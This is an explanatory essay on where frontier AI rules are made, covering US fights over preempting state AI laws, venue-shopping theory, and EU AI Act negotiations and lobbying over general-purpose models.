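# Where frontier AI rules are made: AI-specific venues and general digital, trade and defence legislation

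## What a policy venue is and which ones make frontier AI rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Governments regulate those companies partly through meetings about AI and laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and partly through decisions on other subjects, including defence, export controls, public spending and trade. A proposal's sponsors often have some choice about where to introduce it, and they can try elsewhere if it fails.

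In 2025, for example, Republicans in the US Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They first put the ban in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). In November House leaders were offering similar language for the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, dropped that plan within weeks, telling reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but that "we're still looking at other places" (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *Scalise*). Another place was a package of children's online safety bills, which the ban's supporters hoped would attract votes from both parties (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). By June 2026 the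 White House was negotiating with senators over a three-year block on state AI regulation in exchange for passing online safety laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

None of these bills was about AI, and moving the ban from one to another meant rewriting it. A Senate rule requires budget bills of this kind to deal with spending and revenue, so the Senate's drafters turned an outright ban into a condition on federal broadband grants. A year later, the proposed ban was for three years instead of ten, and the online safety laws were offered in exchange for it.

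### Venues, and the people who choose among them

A venue is an institution with authority to make or block a decision on an issue, or a procedure within such an institution. Procedures count as venues because they change what a proposal needs to pass. An ordinary bill in the US Senate usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, while a budget bill passed through reconciliation needs only a simple majority. The 2025 budget bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

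An AI-specific venue is a bill, body or meeting whose main subject is AI. A general venue has a different main subject, but its decisions still bind AI developers. Legislators use general venues for riders, which are provisions attached to a bill on another subject. The best place for a rider is a must-pass bill, which legislators feel they have to enact whatever else is in it. The standard American example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Unlike a bill with riders, an omnibus is a single proposal designed from the start to amend several existing laws.

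Venue shopping means seeking out the venue where one's proposal is most likely to succeed. In *The "Mouse That Roared"*, a study of Canadian campaigns against lawn and garden pesticides, Pralle (2006) also applies the term to advocates' defensive efforts to keep an issue out of venues they would rather avoid, and warns that shopping sometimes backfires. The ban on state AI laws fits this defensive use well, because its sponsors were looking for a favorable bill in Congress to close all fifty state legislatures to the issue at once.

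Lawyers use the same phrase, or "forum shopping", for a litigant's choice of court, but the two practices are only partly alike. A litigant looks for the judge most likely to rule in its favour under existing law. The other party can ask the judge to transfer or dismiss the case, and whoever loses on the merits ordinarily cannot bring the same claim again elsewhere. People who shop for a policy venue want to create or prevent a new rule. No judge reviews their choice, and they can work in several venues at once and try again even after losing a vote 99 to 1. The two practices overlap when someone goes to court to change policy. For example, in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*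 (2026).

Actors who want the same outcome are a side, and they become a coalition when they also coordinate. By Quinlan's account, state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and several privacy groups opposed the ban in the budget bill. Many of them may never have spoken to each other. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, coordinated by co-sponsoring the amendment that removed the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Sides form around a particular proposal, and people change sides when the terms change. Less than a year after the amendment, Blackburn was leading the work on the package that would trade a three-year block on state AI rules for online safety laws.

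### Who counts as a frontier developer

"Most capable at a given time" is too vague for a statute, so legislators use numerical thresholds. The most common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, had the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

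The EU AI Act has a wider legal category, the general-purpose AI model, which people can use for many different tasks. Developers of these models have some basic duties, and further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a model can be subject to the EU's further duties and still fall below the threshold in both US bills. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, and eventually models far behind the frontier will exceed it. A revenue test partly offsets this by sparing small firms.

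### How the United States makes rules

In each chamber of Congress, a bill normally goes first to the standing committee that covers its main subject, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The ban on state AI laws entered the budget bill through the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose jurisdiction covers telecommunications and much of consumer protection. The committee approved the ban on May 13, 2025, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Defence bills start in the Armed Services committees, whose leaders negotiate the final text together with the leadership of each chamber.

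Committee chairs defend their jurisdiction because their influence comes from it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, has declined to rule out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their own committees.

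State legislatures are also policy venues. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, the most relevant here being its power over commerce between states, and leaves the states a general power to legislate. Both can therefore regulate a model sold across the country. California, for example, requires developers to file information on catastrophic risks from their models. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a main author of AI bills in the House, has described the aim as a "federal lane" and a "state lane", with Congress drawing the boundary first. Drawing it is difficult because both levels want to regulate how companies build frontier models.

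When federal and state rules overlap, federal law can displace state law. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which puts valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could comply with both laws, when the state law would obstruct the federal one, or when federal regulation fills the whole field. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which bars only weaker ones. For example, Utah's HB 286 would have given developers fifteen days to report a safety incident. If a federal law allowed thirty days, a ceiling would displace a fifteen-day state deadline, while a floor would displace only state deadlines longer than thirty days.

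The choice between the two is the main dispute over the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would ban states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would replace this ban with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast. She has not released the full text.

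The 2025 ban was cruder than either, because it included no federal standard to replace the state laws. Readers disagree about its reach. Hung describes it as closing off even the possibility of new state laws. Cantwell, who fought the ban, says states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them. The House version supports her reading. As quoted by PolitiFact, it barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. In practice the difference may have been small, since, as Cantwell herself points out, few legislatures would bother to pass laws they could not enforce.

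Federal agencies also make rules, but an agency's rule binds only if a statute enacted by Congress has given the agency power over the matter. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond that power. Agencies usually publish a draft and take comments before a rule takes effect, but an interim rule can take effect first. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department used an interim rule to address a loophole through which Chinese AI developers were renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such a rule is quicker to obtain than a statute, and easier for a later administration to undo, because neither step requires a vote in Congress.

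Other executive documents carry less force. An executive order directs how federal agencies use their existing powers, and a policy statement sets out how an agency interprets the law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed every federal move of this kind, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, no court had ruled on the agency's theory.

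### How the European Union makes rules

In the EU, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can normally propose a law. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member governments. Each works out its own amendments. In the Parliament, the lead committees do most of this work, and one member, the rapporteur, leads the drafting. The Council usually decides by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

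Negotiators from the three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must each approve it. Much of the final wording comes from these meetings. The AI Act took this route. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024.

A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets goals that each state must write into its own law. EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law, so the EU, like the US, debates whether its rules should be a ceiling or a floor for those of its states. In the EU this debate is about "harmonisation". Lobbyists can't get a member of the Parliament to add an AI clause to an unrelated budget or defence law, as they can with a member of Congress, because the Commission controls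 which laws are proposed. The nearest equivalent is an omnibus, which they would have to persuade the Commission to propose.

### The main venues

| Venue | Main subject | Who controls the text | Does the result bind? | A frontier-AI rule it has produced or considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and approve | Yes, across the EU | Extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
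| AI bills in US state legislatures | AI | Sponsors and committee chairs; the governor can veto | Yes, within the state, unless federal law preempts | California's filings on catastrophic risk |
| AI bills in Congress | AI | Sponsors, committee chairs and chamber leaders | Yes, once enacted | FRONTIER Act, for developers above 10^26 operations (pending) |
| International AI summits | AI | Host and participating governments | No | Company pledges at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks |
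| EU digital omnibus | Digital law in general | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and approve | Yes, across the EU | Proposal for central supervision of systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models |
| US budget reconciliation | Taxes and spending | Majority-party leaders and committee chairs, within the Senate's budget rule | Yes | Ban on enforcing state AI laws (removed) |
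| US defence bill (NDAA) | Defence | Armed Services and chamber leaders | Yes | Limits on AI chip sales to China (under negotiation) |
| US export-control rules | Trade in sensitive goods | Commerce Department, under powers from Congress | Yes | Interim rule on renting restricted chips abroad |
| Military contracts | Purchasing | The defence ministry and the company | Only the parties | Terms on what armed forces may do with a model |
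| Trade agreements | Trade | National negotiators; legislatures approve or reject | Yes, between governments | Limits on forced disclosure of source code, as in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement |

A venue devoted to AI does not necessarily produce stronger rules than a general one. Summits deal with frontier models more directly than almost any other body, but they bind nobody. A Commerce Department rule on chip exports controls who can get the hardware to train these models, even though it contains little about the models themselves.

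### Where the line falls

The difference between AI-specific and general venues is one of degree. Congress has no standing committee on AI, so even a bill solely about AI starts in a committee that handles other subjects too, often one on commerce. AI bills also cover related subjects. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a 269-page draft that centred on safety plans and audits for the largest developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft also included tougher penalties for AI-assisted fraud, research on jobs and money for university scholarships, and it assigned oversight to an office of the Commerce Department.

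A venue is AI-specific if AI is the main subject of the bill or body in which the decision is made. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is therefore AI-specific, whichever committee takes it up. If its sponsors attached the same text to the defence bill, the venue would be general, because the people negotiating the final version would be there to settle defence policy and could drop the AI provisions to save the rest.

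Some cases are hard to classify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a digital omnibus to simplify EU rules on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, and one of its two draft regulations consisted almost entirely of amendments to the AI Act. That draft would count as AI-specific on its own, but the package counts as general because the Commission presented it as a simplification of digital law.

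## Why the same proposal fares differently in different venues

Suppose a legislator wants developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the government. She could introduce a separate bill, add the requirement to the defence bill or press an agency to write it into a rule. Even if the wording were identical, different people would decide in each venue, under different voting rules and with different ideas of what the requirement was for. Political scientists have studied such differences since at least the 1950s, mostly in fields other than AI, such as nuclear power and pesticides.

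### Drafters and vetoes

Whoever writes the first text has an advantage, because everyone else has to find votes to change it. In a legislature the drafter is usually a committee, whose members may want something different from the full chamber. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones review models of the US Congress in which "high demanders", legislators who want more of a policy than their colleagues do, fill the committee responsible for it. Such a committee writes bills that favour its members' constituents. The rest of the chamber accepts these bills, partly because committee members know the subject better, unless they stray too far from what the majority wants. A drafter therefore has the most freedom on subjects that other legislators know and care little about.

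Vetoes favour those who want to keep things as they are, because they need to stop a new rule at only one stage. For example, if a bill had a 70 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would have a 24 percent chance of passing all four. Removing one stage would raise that to 34 percent, which helps explain why budget bills appeal to sponsors who cannot find 60 votes in the Senate.

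Opponents can also use one venue to block a change they failed to stop in another. Pralle, in *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change*, calls this a "veto strategy". She suggests that the strategy becomes harder to use as public attention grows, because people then press every level of government to act.

### Policy images

A policy image is the shared understanding of what an issue is about, and people in different venues respond to different images. Members of an armed services committee spend their time on military threats, so they will probably see a limit on chip sales to China as a way to slow a rival's army, while members of a trade committee may see lost exports. *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) builds on Baumgartner and Jones in treating this "image receptivity" as one of the things that make a venue accessible. Advocates can describe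 their proposal in terms that suit the venue, or they can move when the prevailing image changes, though the new venue may be no more receptive.

If one image dominates for long enough, a small circle of officials and interest groups can run a policy area with little interference. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It depends on the image as much as on formal powers, since outsiders who think a policy is going well have little reason to get involved.

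Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is American nuclear power. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) recalls that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were equally sure that it was dangerous. According to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, perceptions of nuclear power turned negative before new participants entered the conflict, and the change helped to bring them in. It also cautions that researchers still do not know what drives such shifts. Advocates may therefore wait a long time for a new image to open up a venue.

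In her work on Canadian pesticide campaigns, Pralle separates a policy's image from the principles people use to judge it, and argues that a change of principle can matter far more than a change of image. For example, two legislators could agree that frontier AI is a security issue but disagree about whether developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, or the government must show that it is dangerous before intervening.

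### Visibility and the size of a conflict

Some venues decide in public and others largely out of sight, which affects who takes part. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, explained why this matters with a fight between two men, Tom and Dick. If Harry joins in, the balance of forces changes whatever he does, so Tom, if he is losing, has a reason to bring Harry in, and Dick has a reason to keep him out. Schattschneider called the widening of a conflict its "socialization" and the narrowing its "privatization". He thought much lobbying begins when the losers of a private dispute appeal to public authority for help.

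In his view, the most effective way to keep a conflict small is to keep it out of government altogether, for instance by giving no public body the power to deal with it. The proposed 2025 ban on enforcing state AI laws, which came with no federal standard, would have partly done this.

Schattschneider thought that no procedure could be neutral because every set of rules makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. In his words, "organization is the mobilization of bias". He also disagreed with the common opinion that slow procedures, such as passing a bill through two chambers, are undemocratic. Delay, he thought, gives the losing side time to find allies. Each extra stage protects the status quo by giving opponents another chance to stop a bill, but it also gives both sides another chance to recruit outsiders.

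Publicity does not always help the side that wants more government action. Schattschneider's example was public housing, whose opponents pushed for local referenda on individual projects to draw voters' attention to the policy. He also warned that the greatest danger to any cause is a bigger, unrelated conflict that takes away the public's attention. A defence bill contains many such conflicts, which helps a sponsor who wants an AI clause to pass unnoticed but hurts one who needs public support to keep it in.

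### Expertise and access

Agencies need technical information to write rules, and companies often have the most of it. *Interest Groups as Multi-Venue Players* (Varone, Gava and colleagues, 2018) cites repeated findings that this gives business groups an advantage in agencies. Citizen groups have volunteers and causes with wide appeal, which help more in visible settings such as parliaments and referendum campaigns. Companies' advantage is likely to be large for rules on frontier models, because much of the relevant evidence comes from developers' own tests.

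Ley and Weber sort a group's resources into political, legal and technical ones, which they match roughly with legislatures, courts and agencies. A group's strength matters in comparison with that of its opponents in the same venue. They studied a dispute over farmers in Idaho and Washington State who burned their fields after harvesting grass seed, sending smoke into nearby cities. In Idaho, a coalition called Safe Air for Everyone had about 400 members in 2002. It faced some fifty farming operations whose association raised money through a fee on each burned acre. The coalition had little hope of outweighing the growers in the state legislature, and it went to court. Campaigners in Washington with the same goal first tried a collaborative process, then turned to local and state authorities. Both campaigns won tighter limits on burning.

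Money and expertise give a group more control in some venues than in others. Judges must follow precedent and career officials must follow administrative law, so even a dominant industry can lose in front of them. Legislators have more freedom to reward whoever can help them, which is one reason a well-funded group may prefer a legislature to a court.

### Voting on a package

A legislator who dislikes a rider may still vote for the bill that carries it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she values the main bill at +10, the rider at −4, and passing nothing at zero. She would reject the rider alone but accept the package, because 10 − 4 = 6 is better than zero.

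The sponsors lose this advantage if there is a separate vote on removing the rider, because she would then compare 6 with 10 and vote to remove it. Sponsors therefore try to avoid that vote, for example by adding the rider to a final negotiated text that each chamber can only accept or reject.

Now suppose that the bill cannot pass without a certain group of legislators, who also value the main bill at +10 but the rider at −12. The package is worth −2 to them, so they would vote against it. Leaders who care about the main bill will drop the rider. How strongly legislators oppose a rider can matter more than how many oppose it. A hundred legislators who value it at −4 would still vote for the package, while a dozen who value it at −12 could force its removal if their votes were decisive.

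The example assumes that the main bill dies if the package fails. If leaders were sure to bring back the bill without the rider a week later, even the legislator at −4 would do better to reject the package and wait for the full 10. A hard deadline makes waiting risky, so sponsors have a reason to add riders late.

Deadlines had a similar effect in international talks over who owns seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. When negotiators handled this question as part of a much larger agenda, they usually reached some agreement even though their views conflicted. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* attributes this to public deadlines and the difficulty of holding up everything else over one topic, rather than to clever trades between issues.

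Agreements reached as part of a package were often vague. In the trade round that created the World Trade Organization, governments agreed to protect plant varieties with either patents or an "effective" system of their own, and to review the compromise after four years. Specialised talks at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) moved fast when the main parties agreed but otherwise stalled. Including a proposal in a package may therefore improve its chances of becoming law but leave the hard questions to whoever applies the law.

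### How groups choose a venue

An advocate has to weigh all of this at once. A simple way to do so is to estimate the expected gain from each venue:

expected gain = chance of winning × value of the win − cost of the campaign

Suppose Congress had a committee on AI, and a group could either take its proposal there or try to add it to the defence bill. The numbers below are invented.

| Venue | Chance of winning | Value of the win | Cost | Expected gain |
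|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI committee | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Defence bill | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| AI committee, once opponents organise there | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

A win in the defence bill is worth less because the bill's negotiators would accept only a narrower version of the proposal. The group still prefers the AI committee at first, since its expected gain there is 15, compared with 12 in the defence bill. If opponents organise in the committee and halve the group's chance of winning, the expected gain there falls to 5 and the group moves to the defence bill. The two venues are equally attractive, at 12 each, when the chance of winning in the committee is 0.17. Opponents can benefit without defeating the proposal in committee, because the group moves to a venue where a win is worth 40 instead of 100.

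This assumes that the group can afford only one campaign. If it could afford both, and opponents had not yet organised, it would have a 0.2 chance of winning 100 in committee and, if that failed, a 0.5 chance of winning 40 in the defence bill. Its expected gain would be 20 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 − 13 = 23, which is more than it could expect from either venue alone, provided that a loss in committee does not hurt its chances elsewhere. Poor groups often lack the money to hedge in this way.

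*Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003), a study of campaigns over Canadian forests, found that the search for a venue can be more experimental than venue-shopping theory implies, and that groups also choose venues to suit their organisational needs and identities. An organisation of lawyers, for instance, may sue because its staff know how to and its donors expect it. Ley and Weber interpret Pralle as saying that such preferences cause groups to miss opportunities in other venues. But some groups change venues because they have come to understand the problem differently, and the clean-air campaigners Ley and Weber studied changed course after their first choices disappointed them.

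Keeping an issue out of a venue can matter as much as finding a good one. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Casey, a small Wisconsin town that had restricted pesticide use, holding that federal law did not preempt such local rules. Campaigners appeared to have gained thousands of new venues, but the pesticide industry was better prepared, as Pralle recounts in *Timing and Sequence*. Within a month, 180 companies and organisations had formed a coalition to lobby for state laws barring towns from regulating pesticides. The industry had good contacts in the state legislatures. Twenty states passed such laws in 1992 and 1993, and the total later reached forty-one. One industry representative complained that a town could pass a rule in two or three weeks, before companies had a chance to comment.

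In Canada the pesticide industry suffered. The town of Hudson, Quebec, banned non-essential pesticides on lawns and gardens in 1991, and other Quebec towns copied it. The industry had few contacts in town councils and tried to stop the bylaws in court. In 2001 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the towns' authority, which removed the legal doubts that had held back councils in other provinces. Before the ruling, only one municipality outside Quebec had passed such a bylaw. By spring 2005 about seventy municipalities across the country had passed one, close to half of them since the ruling.

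The two courts reached much the same conclusion, but opposite sides benefited in the two countries. Pralle attributes the difference mainly to timing. American companies had organised before their ruling, while Canadian campaigners had ten years of practice before theirs. A venue's features therefore do not settle the outcome by themselves. A decision in one venue can set off a contest in another, and the side that is ready for that contest has the advantage.

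### What happens to losers and winners

Varone and colleagues use two hypotheses from Beyers and Kerremans to predict what a group will do after losing in one venue and how well it will fare. Under the compensation hypothesis, weak groups make up for a loss in one venue by going to another, so a system with many venues spreads influence more evenly. Under the persistence hypothesis, groups that are strong in one venue are also strong in the others, so extra venues mostly give them more places to win.

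Varone and colleagues expect the answer to depend on how a country connects its institutions. In California, a group that loses at the ballot box can try the courts, and many do. By one count they cite, opponents challenged about 69 percent of the state's ballot initiatives in the 1970s and 1990s, and courts struck down at least part of 38 percent of those that voters had adopted. A Swiss group has fewer second chances because the country's highest court cannot declare a federal law unconstitutional. But a strong Swiss group can threaten to force a referendum while officials are still consulting on a bill, and so gain influence before parliament sees it. That group then has reason to stay involved at every later stage, and it gains more contacts as it does.

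A group's move to another venue after a defeat is not enough to confirm the compensation hypothesis. The sponsors of the ban on state AI laws looked for another bill after their Senate defeat, but they were not a weak group, since their allies included the House majority leader. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers have to follow the same groups through several venues and compare how often each group succeeds.

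### Forum shopping among states

Governments also choose between venues. On many subjects no single international body is in charge, and several treaties or organisations with different members and purposes cover parts of the same problem. Raustiala and Victor call such a collection a regime complex if its parts overlap and none ranks above the others. They expected governments to take their proposals to whichever body suited them best, which they call forum shopping, and their history of plant genetic resources supports this.

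Developing countries had a majority at the FAO, and in 1983 the FAO declared plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, which nobody could own. The United States, with some support from the European Union, wanted patents and similar rights, and pursued them in the trade talks, where it could link intellectual property to the access to foreign markets that developing countries wanted. Developing countries in turn used the negotiations for the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which had begun with conservation, to demand a share of the profits from their plants.

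The convention and the World Trade Organization have broadly the same members, yet their rules diverged. Raustiala and Victor attribute this partly to who did the negotiating. Environment ministries dominated the convention talks and trade ministries dominated the WTO talks, so a single government could take different positions on the same question. The choice of forum affected what a state asked for as well as its chances of getting it.

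Conflicts between rules in two treaties are also harder to settle than conflicts between federal and state law, because neither treaty outranks the other. Negotiators often add a "savings clause" meant to protect obligations under an existing treaty, but lawyers disagree about how well these clauses work. Governments sometimes create a conflict deliberately, writing a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another and hoping to force the other side to renegotiate. Raustiala and Victor call this tactic "strategic inconsistency".

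## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most other AI alone. A general-purpose model is hard to place in such a scheme because it has no single use, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). National governments and members of the Parliament therefore had to add rules for these models while negotiating the rest of the law, and developers had more than two years to lobby them.

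### Four versions of the law

The Council agreed its position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers wanted some of the high-risk duties to cover general-purpose systems too, but left the difficult questions for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argues in *Byte by byte* that this position followed intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that use the models.

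In March 2023 the Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further and proposed classifying as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. The position the Parliament adopted on June 14 replaced the blanket label with a new Article 28b on "foundation models". Stanford researchers had coined the term for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to show regulators the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to disclose that the content was machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

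Negotiators from the three institutions then worked on a common text. In October they considered a top tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into it. The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after a 36-hour session.

The final Act sets two tiers of duties for what it calls "general-purpose AI models". Article 53 requires every developer of such a model to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulating attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure.

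The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would put it over. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

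### What France, Germany, Italy and Mistral got

Mistral, a French start-up with about eighteen employees in 2023, had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. The French government hoped it would build a European rival to ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European large language models. He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and a growing productivity gap with the United States.

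The French government called the Parliament's rules too strict, and Germany, where the start-up Aleph Alpha was building its own models, increasingly agreed. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models in the negotiations, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out, according to reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead.

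They failed to keep the models out of the law, which imposes binding duties and fines. But the terms suited a small European developer. Article 28b would have made every developer of a foundation model examine its risks, while the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. It also exempts openly released models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and Mistral had released its first model openly. Codes of conduct became a code of practice, which developers can use to comply with the duties but which does not replace them. Mistral's relief was temporary, since a company that trains larger models will eventually cross the threshold for systemic risk.

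A threshold that applies the strictest rules only to the largest models can divide companies that would otherwise lobby together, because it benefits small developers. Google, which was certain to be in the top tier, asked negotiators to reject the tiered plan. Microsoft instead argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models, in a paper it sent to governments on October 13, 2023, four days before the plan became public.

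### What companies asked for, and the evidence on influence

Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications. Google said that rules for a top tier would be like regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The argument has some force, because a business that screens job applicants with a model knows far more about the stakes than the model's developer does. But the business usually cannot inspect the training data or remove a dangerous capability, so a law that covered only applications would give people duties they could not carry out.

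The table compares some of the companies' requests, as reported by Corporate Europe Observatory, with the final Act.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications instead of models | Microsoft | Duties for all developers of general-purpose models |
| No separate tier for the most advanced models | Google | A separate tier |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | A public summary of training content |
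| No references to independent experts | Microsoft | Testing may be internal or external |
| Energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Developers document energy consumption |
| An exemption for models not on the market | Microsoft | An exemption for research, development and prototyping before release |

The companies lost on whether to regulate models at all but did better on the details. This does not show that their lobbying caused the outcome. The US government had also suggested, in August 2023, that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The Parliament backed away from the blanket high-risk label after a surge in lobbying, but this also addressed an objection from its own members.

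*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what organisations wanted before the Commission wrote its proposal. It uses a 2020 consultation that drew 1,216 responses, but excludes anonymous submissions, private citizens and organisations from outside the EU, leaving 505. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they worried about harms such as discrimination and how important they considered mandatory requirements such as human oversight. The study averages six answers on each subject.

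Businesses scored an estimated 4.18 for mandatory requirements, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Businesses were also less worried about harms than NGOs, at 3.92 compared with 4.60. Technology companies wanted about the same level of strictness as other businesses. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

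These scores show that businesses accepted regulation in principle, but a company can consider human oversight very important and still oppose a particular clause about it. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and its questions were about AI in general. The study measures preferences, so it cannot show whose preferences prevailed.

Meeting counts measure lobbying a little more directly. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 by October 12. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten of the Commission meetings, almost as many as all civil society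 groups together.

In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory puts the corporate share of meetings at 66 percent for MEPs and 86 percent for the Commission. It describes the MEPs' meetings as being about the AI Act, but it counted any meeting whose title or related field mentioned AI. MEPs may also have left some meetings out of the register. The Observatory wants the EU to restrict technology companies' access to policymakers, so it has a stake in how people read the figures. Even accurate counts of meetings do not measure influence, because an official may meet a company ten times and reject its request, or adopt an argument after hearing it once.

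### Who wrote the code of practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The code of practice was meant to supply that detail. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, while about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process.

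Developers had better access than most other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes separate workshops in which developers met the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. Some 350 other organisations could attend plenaries and working-group meetings but not these workshops. They had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others voted on them, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

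Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, although they had a practical purpose, since the drafters needed developers' knowledge of their own models. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

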